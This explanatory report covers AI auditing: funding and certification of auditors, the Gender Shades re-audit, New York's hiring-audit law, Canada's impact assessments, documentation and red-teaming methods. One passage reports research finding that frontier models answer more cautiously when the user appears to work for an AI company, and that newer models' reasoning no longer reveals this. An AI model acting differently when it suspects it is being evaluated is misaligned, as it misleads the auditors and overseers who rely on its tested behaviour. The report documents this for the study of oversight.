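- a responsibility matrix, which sets out who should do what at each stage, from the first idea to monitoring
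- an interview guide for leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected communities
- a maturity matrix, which rates the process and the outcome of each stage as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading
- a report template with four overall grades, the lowest of which is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation"

The researchers tried the framework on two systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents, which a large private firm had built and already abandoned by the time the researchers interviewed four employees. The second was a system to help allocate housing assistance, which a public agency was still testing. The researchers interviewed seven people involved in it.

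The interviews revealed problems that testing the models would have missed. Leaders at the private firm had pushed for the document tool because they wanted to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite scant evidence that the tool was feasible. Its designer said the team was "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the model would affect people in need of housing but had no way to find out. Both organisations had lost some knowledge of early decisions when staff left. The researchers conclude that an assessment is most valuable early, when a company can still drop a bad idea cheaply.

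The trial gives much weaker support to the rest of the framework. The researchers applied the framework themselves and had used the first case to develop it. They collected no data, code or performance results from either system, so they tested the interviews far more thoroughly than the assessment of outcomes. They did not interview anyone who needed housing, and one user doubted that such people would understand the questions. Six experts who heard a ten-minute presentation generally thought the framework was sound and usable, but one found it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance. Neither organisation in the trial had time to act on the advice, so the trial cannot show whether the framework improves systems.

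### Who pays the auditors

Few companies will invite scrutiny without getting something in return, and those that do usually choose and pay the auditor. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare this with Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. Money can also influence assessors less directly, for instance if they own shares in the developer or hope to work there.

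Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. If each company contributed 0.05% of its capital spending, a company spending $19 billion a year would pay about $10 million and one spending $100 billion would pay $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would move on from each company after a set period. Companies would no longer choose or pay their own assessors directly, although together they would still supply most of the money.

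In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. Anthropic soon chose the consultancy Accenture as one of its evaluators. It announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It conceded that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic also said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

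Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, four times the largest contribution in Koivula and Tlaie's example. At least for the richest developers, the obstacle is who controls the money more than how much there is. Losing a client would hurt a large firm like Accenture less than a small nonprofit, but Arthur Andersen was also large and still failed in its audits of Enron.

An auditor's right to publish matters as much as who funds the audit. On October 13, Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* relayed a Reuters report that both companies had tried to control what outside auditors published, citing the need to protect confidential information. Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish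 its results. The company also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they evaluate. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions.

Under Amodei's proposal, however, Anthropic can redact material that is sensitive for security, legally privileged or proprietary, but it may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko's article in *Scientific American*, quotes two sceptics. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, worries that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard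 to criticise them. Yet he also insists that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none.

### Who vouches for the auditors

Anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. The UK government considered three ways to help customers tell good auditors from bad ones: certify or register individual auditors, certify particular methods such as a bias audit, or accredit firms. It decided to start with individuals because technical standards for AI are still too few and too new to support the other two options, and certifying a method could suggest a consensus that does not exist. A consortium will first write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills auditors need.

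For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in or around AI assurance. The interviewees agreed that auditors need technical, legal and risk-management knowledge, and that a team is more likely than one person to have all three. They disagreed about who should issue certificates, and many suggested their own organisation. Most wanted a government or national accreditation body to back any scheme, partly to stop interested parties from capturing it.

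Certificates could also mislead. One auditor complained that a company can comply with parts of ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, by doing either very little or an enormous amount. A certificate for auditors could have a similar weakness if clients can't tell a demanding course from an easy one. Experienced auditors may see no need for a certificate, so holding one could come to suggest inexperience. Groves and colleagues conclude that certification is "not a silver bullet", and they recommend separate tracks for different specialisms.

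### Whether auditors can keep pace

Auditors' skills can go out of date as AI systems change. One evaluator told Groves and colleagues that the methods for testing AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major frontier model appears about every 110 days, so an audit that lasts several months may end after the next model has come out. They suggest annual audits for governance, which changes slowly, and more frequent or automated checks for the parts that change fast. A limited review after an unexpected event can take six to eight weeks.

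Qualified people are also scarce. UK assurance firms struggle to find staff with the right mix of skills, and the Frontier Model Forum says few organisations are able to assess frontier models. Chiodo argues that an audit team must match the development team role for role, because it can't audit work that none of its members understand. The UK government has set aside £11 million for new assurance methods, a small sum compared with what Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the state of the science and the independence of the field.

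AI models can answer differently depending on who is asking, a difficulty that auditors of smile detectors never faced. In August 2026 researchers at the nonprofit Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying the apparent identity of the user. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The written reasoning of older models sometimes mentioned that they had recognised the person, but that of newer models no longer does, so the change is harder for auditors to notice.

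Chiodo's remedy is to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that such samples do not help anyone anticipate problems. Auditors who need both kinds of evidence must have access to records of real use and to the model before release. A developer who offers only a test account gives them neither the records nor the time they need before release.

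## What do audits achieve on their own?

Even an auditor with full access can only report findings, and the organisation is usually free to ignore them. Researchers have followed few audits closely enough to say what happened afterwards. The most encouraging case is Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, after which three companies repaired their products. New York City's Local Law 144 required some employers to have yearly audits, but with much less visible effect.

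### Gender Shades and its re-audit

Buolamwini and Gebru tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They chose products from Microsoft and IBM, and Face++ from the Chinese company Megvii. All three were sold to developers for use in apps, so the researchers needed no inside access and could send in pictures as any developer would.

Buolamwini and Gebru did need a better set of photographs. According to Gizmodo, darker-skinned women made up 7.4% of one standard collection of faces and 4.4% of another. If software gets 35% of darker-skinned women wrong and they make up 4.4% of the faces, those mistakes add only 1.5 percentage points to its overall error rate, so a serious fault can go unnoticed. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled a more balanced set from photographs of members of parliament, in which 44.6% of the faces were female and 46.4% were darker-skinned.

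In May 2017, the IBM, Face++ and Microsoft products all did worst on darker-skinned women. Gizmodo reported that IBM's product misclassified 34.7% of them and Face++ 34.5%, while both misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8%, according to The Urban News' *Addressing Gender and Racial Bias in Facial Recognition Technology*.

The researchers disclosed the fault much as security researchers disclose a software vulnerability. In December 2017 they sent the paper to the three companies, with the company names removed, and told them when it would be published. They made the names public in February 2018.

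In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) describe a second test, run in August 2018. They used the same photographs as the first study and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the share of faces that each product misclassified.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
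| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |

All three companies named in the 2018 audit had released new versions of their products within about seven months. Each product still served darker-skinned women worst, but the gap had nearly closed at Microsoft and halved at IBM.

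The cause of the repairs is less clear, because the technology might have been improving anyway. The results for Amazon and Kairos count against this, because more than a year after the first test their products performed about as badly as the named companies' products had at the start. But nobody had run this test on Amazon's and Kairos's products in 2017, so they may have improved from a worse starting point, and two companies are a small comparison group.

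It is also hard to separate the effect of the audit from that of the publicity. IBM released its new version after 66 days, early enough for Buolamwini to link to the updated results when the study came out. It was responding to a private finding, but it knew that publication was coming. General awareness of the problem may not have been enough. Kairos's founder responded publicly to Gender Shades and seemed to take the problem seriously, yet six months later the company's product still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini suspect that naming several competitors at once put pressure on each of them. The most likely explanation is that the companies needed both to be shown errors that the usual test photographs had hidden and to know when their customers would see them.

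In the second test, Raji and Buolamwini measured an error rate of 16.97% for IBM's software on darker-skinned women. IBM had announced a rate of 3.46% on its own replica of the test, but it had counted only the answers that its software gave with at least 99% confidence.

The repairs did not extend to every use of the technology. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST published a study of 189 face-recognition algorithms. When the software checked whether two photographs showed the same person, it produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. IBM also created a privacy problem when it tried to collect more varied faces, because it used photographs from Flickr without the consent of the people in them.

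In June 2020, after large protests over racial justice in the US, IBM left the face-recognition market. Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until there was a federal law. Campaigners and legislators had cited the Gender Shades audit in letters to companies and regulators, and several cities had begun to restrict or ban face recognition. The audit supplied evidence for these decisions, but much of the pressure came from elsewhere.

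### What New York's law requires

Buolamwini and Gebru chose their own targets, whereas New York City tried to make auditing routine through *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021). The City Council passed it in November 2021, and it became law without the mayor's signature. The city postponed it twice while writing the detailed rules, and it took effect in July 2023.

The law covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion. Besides commissioning the yearly audit and publishing a summary, an employer must tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool and which qualities the tool assesses. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one unless another law requires it.

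The audit consists mainly of impact ratios by sex and race. If the tool gives scores instead of picking people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and the law does not require figures on age or disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, discuss the problems their audit firm met when it built software for these calculations, including unreliable data, the choice of groups and the impact ratio itself.

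The bigger weakness lies in the law's scope. A tool falls under the law only if it will "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and the city's rules define this narrowly. The employer must do at least one of the following:

- rely on the tool's output alone
- give the output more weight than any other single criterion
- use the output to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way

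Suppose two employers rent the same résumé-scoring software. One gives the score a weight of 40%, the interview 35% and references 25%, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score 35% and the interview 40%, so it does not. Someone who applied to both would have the protection of an audit at only one.

Each employer makes this judgement about itself. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, points out that there is no formal way to challenge the decision. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls the employers' discretion "unfettered". The law also places its duties on employers, although most of them rent their tools from vendors outside the city's reach. An employer and its auditor may therefore be unable to see the vendor's training data.

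The fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. An employer with a poor impact ratio might still risk a fine rather than publish the ratio, because federal regulators or rejected applicants could use it as evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more. The law doesn't protect an employer that publishes honestly from such a case.

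### What researchers and the state found

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits in the autumn of 2023. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up mainly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, along with leading internship providers. Acting as keen job seekers, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, but they did not submit applications. The researchers checked the students' findings and then wrote to the employers in case the search had missed anything.

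They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit. The sample leans towards professional jobs, so the rate may differ for other jobs, but other counts were also low. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a total of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

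These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer may not use such a tool, or may have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the law does not apply to it. It may have sent its notices by email or post, which the law allows, or put its audit on a page that the students did not find. But it may also be in breach because it has never heard of the law, is using the tool while it looks for an auditor, or has decided not to publish its audit. An outsider cannot tell which explanation is correct, so the researchers can count only the employers who comply. They call this situation "null compliance".

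Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Another employer had published an audit but argued, in a long disclaimer above it, that the law did not cover its tool.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students began their search. *Null Compliance* cannot prove that employers hid bad results, but the pattern is what one would expect if they did. The reports also omitted about a fifth of the ratios because the groups were too small, and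 most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous people.

Candidates could do little with the reports that remained. They had to find them among privacy notices and diversity statements, and only 31% of the documents that students flagged as possible audits were audits. None of the reports explained the ratios well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. A candidate would also need to know how biased the human alternative was, and no law requires employers to publish that.

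According to *Null Compliance*, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had no power to investigate missing audits on its own initiative and had to rely on complaints. The researchers knew of no complaints at the time. Candidates would have found it hard to complain, since they could not tell whether the law covered the tool that had rejected them.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies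 and found at least 17 potential problems. These were not confirmed violations, but a few borderline cases cannot explain the difference. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, and the Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective".

The department agreed to most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, ask companies to demonstrate their tools. Predictions of tougher enforcement warrant some caution, because many come from firms that sell compliance services. DLA Piper advises employers on compliance, and DCI Consulting, which published *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, sells the audits themselves. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees,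 which would have been useful before the city wrote the first law.

Local Law 144 may still have done some good. *Null Compliance* suggests that the law's main benefit could be making employers pause, measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. The employer that stopped using its tools in New York is an example. Nobody knows whether its candidates are better off, since that depends on how fairly the people who replaced the software treat them.

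### Audits that lend credit to harmful systems

Some critics worry more about the audits that do take place, because an organisation can use a weak audit to make a harmful system look respectable. Goodman and Tréhu's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (German Marshall Fund, 2022) compares this practice, known as audit-washing, to greenwashing, in which a company claims environmental credit for trivial measures. The risk is greatest when an audit has no clear standard, because then no result counts as a failure.

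*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) gives ORCAA's audit of HireVue as one example. HireVue decided what the auditors would examine, then told customers that its video-interview product had passed a civil-rights audit. The paper adds that critics found the audit too general to support any specific demand. HireVue did say it would stop analysing candidates' faces, but only after a privacy group had filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency.

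A favourable report can also miss serious violations. The FTC often requires companies that have violated people's privacy to commission an outside assessment of their privacy programme. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, even though several courts had ruled against its services during the same period. Goodman and Tréhu distinguish these assessments from audits because they measure a company against its own goals, but a customer reading one may not notice the difference.

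Even a severe and independent audit may change little. In 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil-rights groups, Facebook commissioned Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the lawyer Megan Cacace to examine its record on civil rights. In their July 2020 report, they criticised how the company handled hate speech and election misinformation, and called some of its decisions about President Trump's posts "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook had not committed to following their recommendations, and its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised to adopt more of them but not all. Rashad Robinson, the president of a group that had campaigned for the audit, called the audit "a road map without a vehicle". Murphy later said that it had produced important results, which subsequent scandals overshadowed. The audit was not specifically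 about algorithms, but an AI audit has the same weakness if there are no agreed consequences.

Some scholars object that a fairness audit can make a tool that does not work seem credible. For example, an auditor who checks whether face-analysis software scores men and women equally may leave readers thinking that a face reveals how well someone will do a job. To avoid this, the auditor would have to be willing to conclude that nobody should use the tool.

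Critics find some audits less suspect than others. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, distinguishes third-party audits such as Gender Shades from others because the auditors have no contract with the company. Birhane and colleagues compared 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 with examples from journalism, civil society, government, law firms and consultancies, and found large differences between auditors. Only some of the audits led to consequences for the organisations concerned. Academics often stopped at measurement. Among their audits of products, models and algorithms, 32.5% of the abstracts mentioned bias but only 14% mentioned accountability.

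Journalists had the most visible effects. For example, investigations by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a settlement in which the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using an audience-selection tool for housing advertisements. Civil-society groups often went to court. The American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction in Idaho against welfare cuts for people with developmental disabilities, which an algorithm had determined. This comparison probably makes both groups look more effective than they are, because Birhane and colleagues took their non-academic examples from prominent organisations, and an investigation that nobody acted on is less likely to become well known. Academic work can also take years to have an effect.

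To make audits more useful, Goodman and Tréhu want every audit requirement to specify who conducts the audit, what it covers, why and by what standard. They also want consequences for organisations that fall short. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) recommends requiring disclosure of the main findings, setting up a system for reporting harms, and giving the people most likely to be harmed a role in the audit.

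These proposals answer much of the criticism. HireVue could not have set the audit's scope if someone else had fixed the criteria, and customers could have judged the result themselves if the report had been freely available. Auditors who work to a published standard can also find that a system fails it. In March 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that six of the nine government algorithms it examined did not meet its published criteria.

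But New York's experience shows the limits of this reply. Local Law 144 fixed a formula and required publication, but employers could decide that they were exempt, and a bad result had no direct consequence under the law. Fixed criteria may also lead companies to treat the standard as the most they need to do, so that a vendor whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.81 has little reason to aim for 0.95.

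### When an audit led to change

The successful audits had several conditions in common, though the cases are too few to show which mattered most. One was that the organisation could not opt out. IBM did not decide whether Gender Shades covered its product, and Facebook did not invite the journalists who investigated its advertising. In New York, by contrast, employers could avoid an audit by changing the weight they gave a score, or commission one and keep the results private.

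The auditors also made specific findings about a named target. Birhane and colleagues consider this more important than whether the audit happens before or after release, or whether the auditor is inside or outside the company. When an audit finds that a product misclassifies a third of darker-skinned women, its engineers know what to repair and customers can compare it with a rival. Facebook's auditors covered so many issues that the company could adopt some recommendations, decline others and still claim progress.

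For an audit to lead to change, somebody with power over the organisation had to care about the result. For the makers of face-analysis software, that meant customers and the press. In other cases, a court or regulator forced the change. The UK's Information Commissioner, for instance, fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data, after an investigation that Birhane and colleagues count as an audit. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit systems in finance, environmental protection and health, and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make companies accountable for their algorithms.

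It also helped that reducing errors on darker-skinned women made IBM's, Microsoft's and Megvii's products more accurate overall and easier to sell. By contrast, an employer whose hiring tool has a poor impact ratio may have to replace the tool, and publishing the ratio could lead to a lawsuit before it brings any benefit. Voluntary audits are therefore likely to work best on faults that a company would want to fix.

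Finally, someone outside the company has to retest the system after the repair. Raji and Buolamwini could do this because they had kept the original photographs and could still buy access to the products. New York has no central collection of audit reports, so researchers cannot easily compare ratios from one year to the next, and after more than three years nobody can say whether the law has reduced discrimination.

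## Which methods find risks before release?

Gender Shades and New York's bias audits examined products that companies were already selling or using. Developers and their customers can look for risks earlier through impact assessment, documentation, testing before release, and consultation with the people a system will affect. An auditor needs criteria before starting work, but these other methods can reveal harms that nobody had written a criterion for.

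### Impact assessment

Since April 2020, Canadian federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for any new system that makes administrative decisions about people or helps officials make them, such as a tool that sorts visa applications.

The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. A department answers it at the start of the design phase, when it can still easily drop the plan, and again before the system goes into use. It must publish the final results. The risk questions cover topics such as why the department wants to automate the decision, how easily it could reverse a decision and what personal data the system uses. They are worth up to 169 points, including 55 for data and 52 for effects on matters such as people's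 rights, health and finances. The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points for safeguards such as bias checks and a way to appeal.

A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, sets the impact level:

- Level I (little or no impact): up to 25%
- Level II (moderate): 26% to 50%
- Level III (high): 51% to 75%
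- Level IV (very high): 76% or more

Suppose a department plans a tool that flags benefit claims for extra checks, and the department's answers earn 90 of 169 risk points. That is 53%, which puts the tool at Level III. If the department also earns 62 mitigation points, just over 80%, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the tool drops to Level II. With 61 mitigation points, it would stay at Level III.

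The level determines what the department must do next. The table follows the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as it stood in April 2023.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published details of the system | Notice and published details of the system |
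| Final decision | May be automatic | May be automatic | A person decides | A person decides |
| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and repeated courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, a June 2025 amendment strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. The government's 2024 draft of that amendment, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, would have extended public notice to Level I. It would also have required departments to record complaints and cases where staff overruled a system, and to use those records to correct the system.

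An impact assessment can reveal harm that follows from a decision even when the system treats every group alike. If the benefits tool delays payments equally often for men and women, an auditor who checks only impact ratios will find no problem. Assessors also have to consider how long the effects last and whether the department can reverse them, including when a claimant loses a home while waiting for a late payment.

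The scoring has weaknesses, however. In the example, a single mitigation point determines whether a person must make the final decision. Departments are also instructed to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they do not know. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but incautious for risk questions. A team that does not know whether it can undo a mistake may score as well as a team that knows it can.

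Adding up points can also hide a severe harm. A system that scored every point for impact and none elsewhere would score 31%, which is only Level II. This is an extreme case, because a decision with severe effects will usually score points in other areas too.

Expert reviewers can correct some of these errors. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, they check the department's answers against its documents and should not continue until the department has dealt with any discrepancies. They then examine the data, the model, its fairness and the plans for managing risk. The department must publish their report or a summary before launch. But it chooses the reviewers, may pay them and can reject their recommendations if it gives reasons.

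A Level I system needs no review, so if a department underestimates a system's risk enough to rate it Level I, no reviewer has a chance to catch the mistake. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps sort employment insurance claims lists a score of 30 points, rated Level I. The version of the questionnaire that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat used in May 2024 had a maximum of 126 points. On that scale, 30 points is 24%, and a score three points higher would have required a review.

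Peer reviews can have a broad scope. For the Government of Canada's *Peer review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, data scientists from the foreign ministry examined a model that identifies routine applications and can approve their eligibility automatically. They aimed to validate the immigration department's assessment, judge its safeguards and identify the residual risk.

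### How good completed assessments are

A department can complete an assessment yet explain little about how a tool might cause harm. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticises a Canadian assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. The form asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes of the decision were very high, and left no room to elaborate. The completed form contained little about why the tool might cause harm. The 2025 update to the form added more detailed questions and more space for explanations, which partly addresses this criticism.

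The officials who run the scheme call it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. The official *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, lists expert review and the timing of publication among the challenges. The World Privacy Forum (2024) also warns that people can misread such scores, especially without good guidance.

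In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined a Canadian system that sorts temporary visa applications by risk. They compared the government's assessment and the expert review with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The official documents emphasised transparency, safeguards and limited impacts. Applicants could not see how officials had reached their decisions, so they compared cases to try to work out the rules.

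The researchers conclude that the assessment did not adequately capture the harm of waiting. Applicants who do not know when they will get an answer cannot easily plan a job or a family visit. The study is limited because people who post on Reddit may be unusually worried or dissatisfied, and they cannot tell whether a delay came from the sorting system or from something else in the visa process. Still, the department could have learned about the uncertainty by asking applicants.

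Other governments have run trials. After a Dutch pilot of assessments focused on fundamental rights, the Government of the Netherlands (2024) published recommendations that included better coordination between public bodies, for instance when several municipalities use the same algorithm, and a clearer account of how these assessments relate to the other checks that public bodies carry out. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* draws on a UK healthcare trial with the NHS AI Lab and calls impact assessments a useful way to establish accountability. The institute, a UK research body, helped to run that trial, so this is partly a judgement on its own work. Opinions about the procedure also don't show whether it reduces harm to patients or citizens.

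### Documentation

Developers write model cards and datasheets while they build a system, and auditors later collect these documents. A model card records the model's purpose, how the developers tested it, its results for different groups and the uses they advise against. A datasheet records why the data was collected, how it was labelled and any known gaps.

These documents can show that a model does not suit its new use. Suppose a city buys a model that predicts which tenants will fall behind on their rent. The model may get excellent results when an auditor tests it on records that the developer set aside from the original data. But the datasheet shows that all the records came from private tenants, and the city wants to use the model in public housing. The test could not reveal this problem because the test records, like the training records, included no public housing tenants.

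Auditors also need documentation to plan their work. Without a statement of the intended use, they cannot tell which errors matter most. If they do not know what data the developer trained the model on, they may test it on examples from that data and overestimate its performance. If the model card describes an older version, a correct finding about that version may be wrong for the one in use.

*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* argues that model cards concentrate on technical details and leave out the wider consequences, while Canada's impact assessments cover the consequences but rarely connect them to design choices. For the rent model, the card might give an error rate and the assessment might mention eviction, but both could omit the fact that the errors fall mostly on tenants with irregular incomes.

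Canada's federal AI register, published in November 2025, shows how incomplete public documentation can be. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed its entries for all 409 systems, which belong to 42 departments and agencies. The topics covered include each system's purpose, main users, developer and data sources, but there is much less information about the judgement staff exercise, the training they need and how they deal with uncertain results. The study found that 86% of the systems serve internal purposes, but an internal tool can still affect the public, for example by determining which files an official reads first.

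The government compiled this first version of the register from existing records, including impact assessments and answers to parliamentary questions, so some of the gaps may come from those records. It plans to improve the register after consultation. The study also examined only the entries, not the systems, so a department may train its staff well even if the register has no record of it. An auditor who finds nothing about training in an entry has to ask the department.

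### Capability tests and red teaming

Capability tests measure whether a system can perform a particular task, including a dangerous one, and red teamers try to make the system fail. An audit may include such tests. In the pymetrics audit, for example, the auditors tried to trick the company's software. But auditors who work to fixed criteria mostly measure known kinds of failure, while red teamers can look for new ones.

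A red team has to begin by deciding what to look for. Take a child welfare agency that plans to use a language model to summarise case files. The team and the agency should agree on:

- the version of the assistant, and whether its safeguards are switched on
- the people who might cause harm, such as a careless caseworker or someone seeking another family's records
- what counts as a failure
- how much time and access the testers get
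- who must act on a serious finding

If the agency only asks the testers to break the assistant, they may spend a week getting it to be rude and never check whether it confuses two children with the same name.

If a tester finds that confusion, the team turns it into a repeatable test, because a single bad summary does not show how common the fault is. The team saves the files, model version and settings, and writes a rule for deciding whether a summary is wrong. It then creates, say, 200 pairs of files with matching names and runs each pair several times, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. This gives the team a failure rate, which it can measure again after every change. The team should hide some of the pairs from the developers, who might otherwise fix the known cases without removing the cause.

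Finding no fault is much weaker evidence than finding one. If a system fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives a useful approximation:

highest failure rate consistent with a clean test ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials

If the assistant summarises 300 randomly chosen files without inventing any details, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, an agency that summarises 20,000 files a year would get about 200 summaries with invented details. About three times out of four, a test of 300 files would miss a fault that affects one file in a thousand.

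Even this calculation is too optimistic for many tests because it assumes that the trials resemble real use. In *Code & conduct*, a report on New York's hiring law, Groves (2024) warns that a system may seem fair in a laboratory but discriminate in real use. Someone who wants the system to fail will also keep trying until something works, so a low failure rate on ordinary files offers little protection against them.

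The privacy test of an early GPT-4, mentioned earlier, exposed a leak only in its later versions, so testers who stopped after the first version would have missed it. This is good evidence that varied tests find faults. It is harder to establish how much harm they prevent, since nobody observes the harm that a repair avoided.

A capability test can mislead in the same way. When a model fails a task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time. The task may also measure the wrong thing, like the biological weapons test that measured textbook knowledge. Testers can therefore state with confidence that a model managed a task under certain conditions, but they need much more evidence to claim that it cannot do the task.

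### Participation

Participation means involving the people a system will affect in decisions about it. An organisation may interview them, hold public meetings or set up a permanent panel. It should record their concerns and what it changed in response. Affected people often know things the developers do not, such as how long an appeal takes or why an honest applicant might leave a question blank. An auditor will miss such problems if the criteria come only from the developer or the law. Groves therefore recommends consulting affected communities when lawmakers choose the definitions and measures for audits.

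Consultation gives people little power. In Canada's questionnaire, it is worth 10 of the 77 mitigation points, up from 2 of 46 in May 2024. A department could earn the other 67 points, or 87%, and qualify for the full deduction without consulting anyone. The Government of Canada recommends including affected groups in expert reviews "where possible" but does not require it. Even a permanent body may only be able to advise. Amsterdam's Participation Council, for example, opposed a welfare-fraud model, but the city still piloted it.

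A more ambitious approach is to let the community help direct the assessment. In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025) discuss such an assessment of a computer vision pilot in San José, California, by AIMLab, a project of the research institute Data & Society. The pilot made a newspaper's front page while the assessment was under way. Young and Kneese ask who should pay for such assessments and, especially, how organisations respond to the evidence. If a city starts listening to residents only after it has bought the equipment and announced the project, it will find it hard to accept that they do not want the project.

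The question of whether a system should exist at all comes up most regularly in impact assessment and participation. Most auditors measure a system against criteria and take its purpose as given. The internal audit designed by Raji and colleagues is an exception, but its first stage includes a social impact assessment. A model card describes a model that somebody has already decided to build, and a red team looks for faults that the developers can repair.

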